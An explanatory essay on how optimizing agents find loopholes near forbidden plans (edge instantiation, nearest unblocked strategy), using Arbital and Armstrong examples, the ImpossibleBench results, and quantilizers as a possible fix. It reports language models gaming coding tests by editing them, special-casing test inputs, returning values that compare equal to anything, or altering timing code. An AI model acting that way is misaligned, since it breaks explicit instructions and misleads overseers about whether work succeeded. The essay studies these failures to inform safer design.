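The standard example is Bill Hibbard's early proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the universe with tiny smiley faces, a case of extremal Goodhart. A tonne of material makes a million one-gram faces or a billion one-milligram ones, so a goal that counts faces and ignores their size favours the smallest.

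A more modest goal may not prevent the problem. Suppose an agent must put at least four buckets of water in a cauldron, and scores 1 for success with no bonus for extra water. It could still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. An agent that accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of success doesn't need the helpers, but Arbital points out that it would also accept flooding the room. Another part of its search, such as a preference for plans that take less memory to store, might then favour the flood. This last step is weaker than the rest of the argument because it shows only that an extreme plan is possible.

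The third premise also fails in some cases. For example, the haulier's best load of peaches was well below the weight limit. Someone setting a goal may also foresee the extreme option and exclude it, although Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* suggests that people tend to overlook such options because they search for normal ones.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose the cauldron's owner foresees the flood and forbids the agent to move more than 50 kg of material. The agent then uses less than 50 kg to build other agents, and those flood the room. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* generalizes from such cases:

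1. The agent searches for plans that serve its goal, and a bad plan X scores highest.
2. Plans similar to X tend to score well for the same reasons.
3. The author can't describe all the bad plans near X, or state exactly what would make a plan good.
4. Therefore, if a rule forbids X, the best remaining plan is often a close neighbour of X and bad in the same way.

In Arbital's main example, an AI is meant to make people happy, and its programmers forbid it to give them heroin. It switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on the banned list, then to paying people to administer heroin. Each new rule blocks the last plan but permits a similar one. The argument does not apply to noughts and crosses, where a rule against playing in the centre has no loopholes because anyone can check all nine squares.

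People also turn to the nearest option that a rule permits. In April 2010 the British government banned the stimulant mephedrone and a broad family of related chemicals. Sellers soon offered naphyrone, a relative that fell just outside the definition, and the government banned that in July. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 took the opposite approach, banning the supply of any psychoactive substance except those on a list that includes alcohol, caffeine and medicines. Arbital similarly recommends that AI systems choose from approved kinds of plan, rather than from all plans except forbidden ones. An approved list acts as a validity domain and has the same drawback, because it also excludes good plans that nobody thought to approve.

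One commenter on the article objected that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes a goal subject to a list of improvised penalties, because that design is hopeless for many reasons. Developers do write lists of prohibitions for language models, but those models don't maximize an explicit formula, so it would take experiments to find out how far the argument applies to them.

### Armstrong's patches

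Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether a system could learn what a set of rules has in common. In its example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner adds a patch, "don't break any white vases". The robot then breaks a blue vase, so the owner adds a patch for blue vases, then one for red vases, and so on. Armstrong suggests treating the patches as examples from which the robot should infer that it must not break any vases.

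He then asks whether a system could make a much larger inference, from patches such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings" to the rule that it must not imprison small children. He leaves the question open. He also notes the danger that the system might learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches.

A learned restriction is still an estimated constraint. A hand-written patch fails in cases just outside its wording, while a learned one is more likely to fail far from the examples it was trained on, which is the extrapolation effect. One commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simplest one. If a person rewards the system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than what the person wanted.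 Armstrong apparently wrote in a later comment that he no longer really agreed with the post.

### Coding tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the rules

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often language models break a written rule to reach a goal. They took coding tasks with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code works, and altered the tests to contradict the task description. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed must have broken its instructions.

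The benchmark contains 349 repairs to real software projects and 103 short programming problems. Each task has two versions, one with a single wrong answer in the tests and one in which two tests contradict each other. In the version with a single wrong answer, GPT-5 passed the tests on 76% of the impossible software repairs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. GPT-5 passed on only 2.9% of the short problems.

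The table shows how the rate changed with the agent's instructions and options, on the version with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter wording, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter wording, software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter wording, software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
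| Option to stop and ask for a person, software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts instead of one, software repairs | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Every version of the instructions included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS" in capitals. The loosest version also asked the model to pass all the tests, which made it impossible to obey in full. When Zhong and colleagues removed that request, GPT-5 and o3 still broke the specification in more than 85% of the short problems. The strictest version told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor its code to the tests. The wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems.

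Many of the violations fit the nearest unblocked strategy. Some models left the tests alone and wrote code that recognized the exact test and returned the expected answer. Others created a value that counted as equal to any text, or wrote code that gave a different answer the second time it ran. These methods technically follow the rule against modifying tests. But the strictest instructions also prohibited tailoring the code to the tests, so in those runs the models were breaking a rule rather than finding a gap in it.

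The models differed in how they broke the rules. On the software repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of their violations, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Zhong and colleagues also made the tests read-only, which blocked the edits that the written rule had only forbidden. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which suggests that it often did not switch to a neighbouring strategy when its usual one was blocked. Read-only access did not stop methods that leave the tests unchanged. Hiding the tests reduced violations to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on solvable tasks.

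Developers have described similar behaviour in their own models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests instead of solving the general problem. OpenAI reported that a model in training learned to end a test program before all its tests had run. Zhong and colleagues cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that o3 altered the function that measures time to get a better score. These reports show that the behaviour occurs outside a benchmark built to provoke it, but not how common it is in ordinary use. The AI models that developers use to monitor agents also miss some violations.

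### Three objections

The two arguments assume an agent that searches for the highest score, but language models are not plain maximizers. They learn mostly by imitating text, and later training pushes them only somewhat toward high scores. The benchmark supports this objection. A model that only maximized its test score would not have gone from 92% to 1% because of a change in wording that left the tests the same. But models that are not plain maximizers can still break rules, and they did so at rates of around 50% under strict wording. The arguments predict the direction of the failures fairly well but their frequency poorly.

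Another objection is that language models understand what a rule is for, and they often do, unlike the robot that needs a separate patch for each colour of vase. When GPT-5 could stop and ask for a person, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, so it must have been able to recognize most of the faulty tests. METR likewise reported in 2025 that models disavowed their cheating when asked about it, so the violations were often not misunderstandings. Armstrong's proposal would let an agent learn what the author wants excluded, but the agent must also give that more weight than finishing the task.

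An agent's search may also be too weak to find the neighbouring strategy. According to Arbital, less advanced agents suffer much less from edge instantiation, so early success may be misleading. Several of the benchmark's results fit this view. More capable models generally broke the rules more often, as did agents with more tools or more attempts. Models also broke the rules more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, perhaps because finding a workaround also requires understanding the code. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rules less often than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7, so training can outweigh the effect of capability. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may break the rules at quite different rates.

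The search need not be very powerful. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. A commenter on Armstrong's post says that when the rules changed, Eurisko found similar strategies that the new rules still allowed. Lenat and the program searched together. He selected and guided its ideas, and credited himself with about 60% of its first tournament win.

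### Quantilizers

One response is to limit how hard the agent optimizes. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016. It requires a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans that careful people would make in the same situation, and a fraction q. The agent

1. ranks the plans by estimated score
2. keeps the top fraction q of the trusted distribution
3. picks one of those at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

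Step 3 makes each remaining plan 1/q times as likely as before and reduces the probability of the other plans to zero. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the trusted distribution.

If q is 1%, the factor is 100. Suppose careful people would use a harmful loophole in one plan out of 100,000. A maximizer uses it every time if it scores highest. The quantilizer uses it in at most one plan out of 1,000, and reaches that rate only if every such plan ranks in the top 1%. The rule's author doesn't need to know which plans are harmful, so the method is useful against unforeseen loopholes. If scores are normally distributed, the chosen plan scores on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean of the trusted distribution. With q = 10%, the harm can rise at most tenfold and the average gain is 1.8 standard deviations.

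The guarantee protects against a loophole only if the loophole is rare in the trusted distribution. If people use it in one plan out of 100, the bound with q = 1% is 100%, which is no protection. An imperfect imitator like the one Cohen and colleagues describe has a 0.5% chance of taking an action that people never take, and a quantilizer could raise that chance to 50%. The guarantee also requires the agent to rank whole plans. If it quantilizes ten successive steps separately, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely.

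The bound is a theorem, but there is little evidence about how well quantilizers work in practice. Ryan Carey tested them in 2019 on three simulated tasks with exploitable rewards and found that they could do better than either imitation or full optimization. Those tasks were far simpler than repairing software. Best-of-n sampling gives indirect evidence, because picking the best of 100 answers also makes no answer more than 100 times as likely. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gold score still fell at large n, so such a cap limits the harm from a flawed score but doesn't ensure that stronger optimization improves the result. Unlike a KL budget, the cap applies to each plan separately, so it also prevents a large increase in the probability of a very rare plan.

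### Failing the task instead of working around the rule

Developers can also tell an agent what to do when it can't finish a task within the rules. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). It also prohibits specific actions, such as offensive cyber operations and evading human oversight (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

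Unlike an ordinary prohibition, the requirement to fail rules out every plan close to a forbidden one. But it is still a written rule, so the agent has to judge what counts as a workaround. Switching to a different software library when the first is unavailable is ordinary problem-solving, but it is a workaround if someone removed the first one on purpose.

Microsoft published the draft before using it in training. Woollacott reports that the company planned to revise it toward the end of 2026 and use the revised version from 2027, so there are no results from models trained on it. The closest evidence comes from ImpossibleBench, which tested giving models the option to stop and ask for a person. The option cut violations by about five sixths for GPT-5 and three quarters for o3, with a relatively small loss of performance on solvable tasks, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.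 That experiment changed only the instructions, whereas Microsoft intends to train the behaviour into its models.

Training would have to reward an honest failure more than a workaround. Suppose a task that passes scores 1, a workaround that reviewers catch scores 0, and reviewers catch 60% of workarounds. A workaround then scores 0.4 on average, so an honest failure must score more than 0.4. But an agent trained this way would also give up on any legitimate task it had less than a 40% chance of solving. If reviewers caught 95% of workarounds, an honest failure would need to score only slightly more than 0.05, and the agent would have much less reason to give up on difficult tasks.
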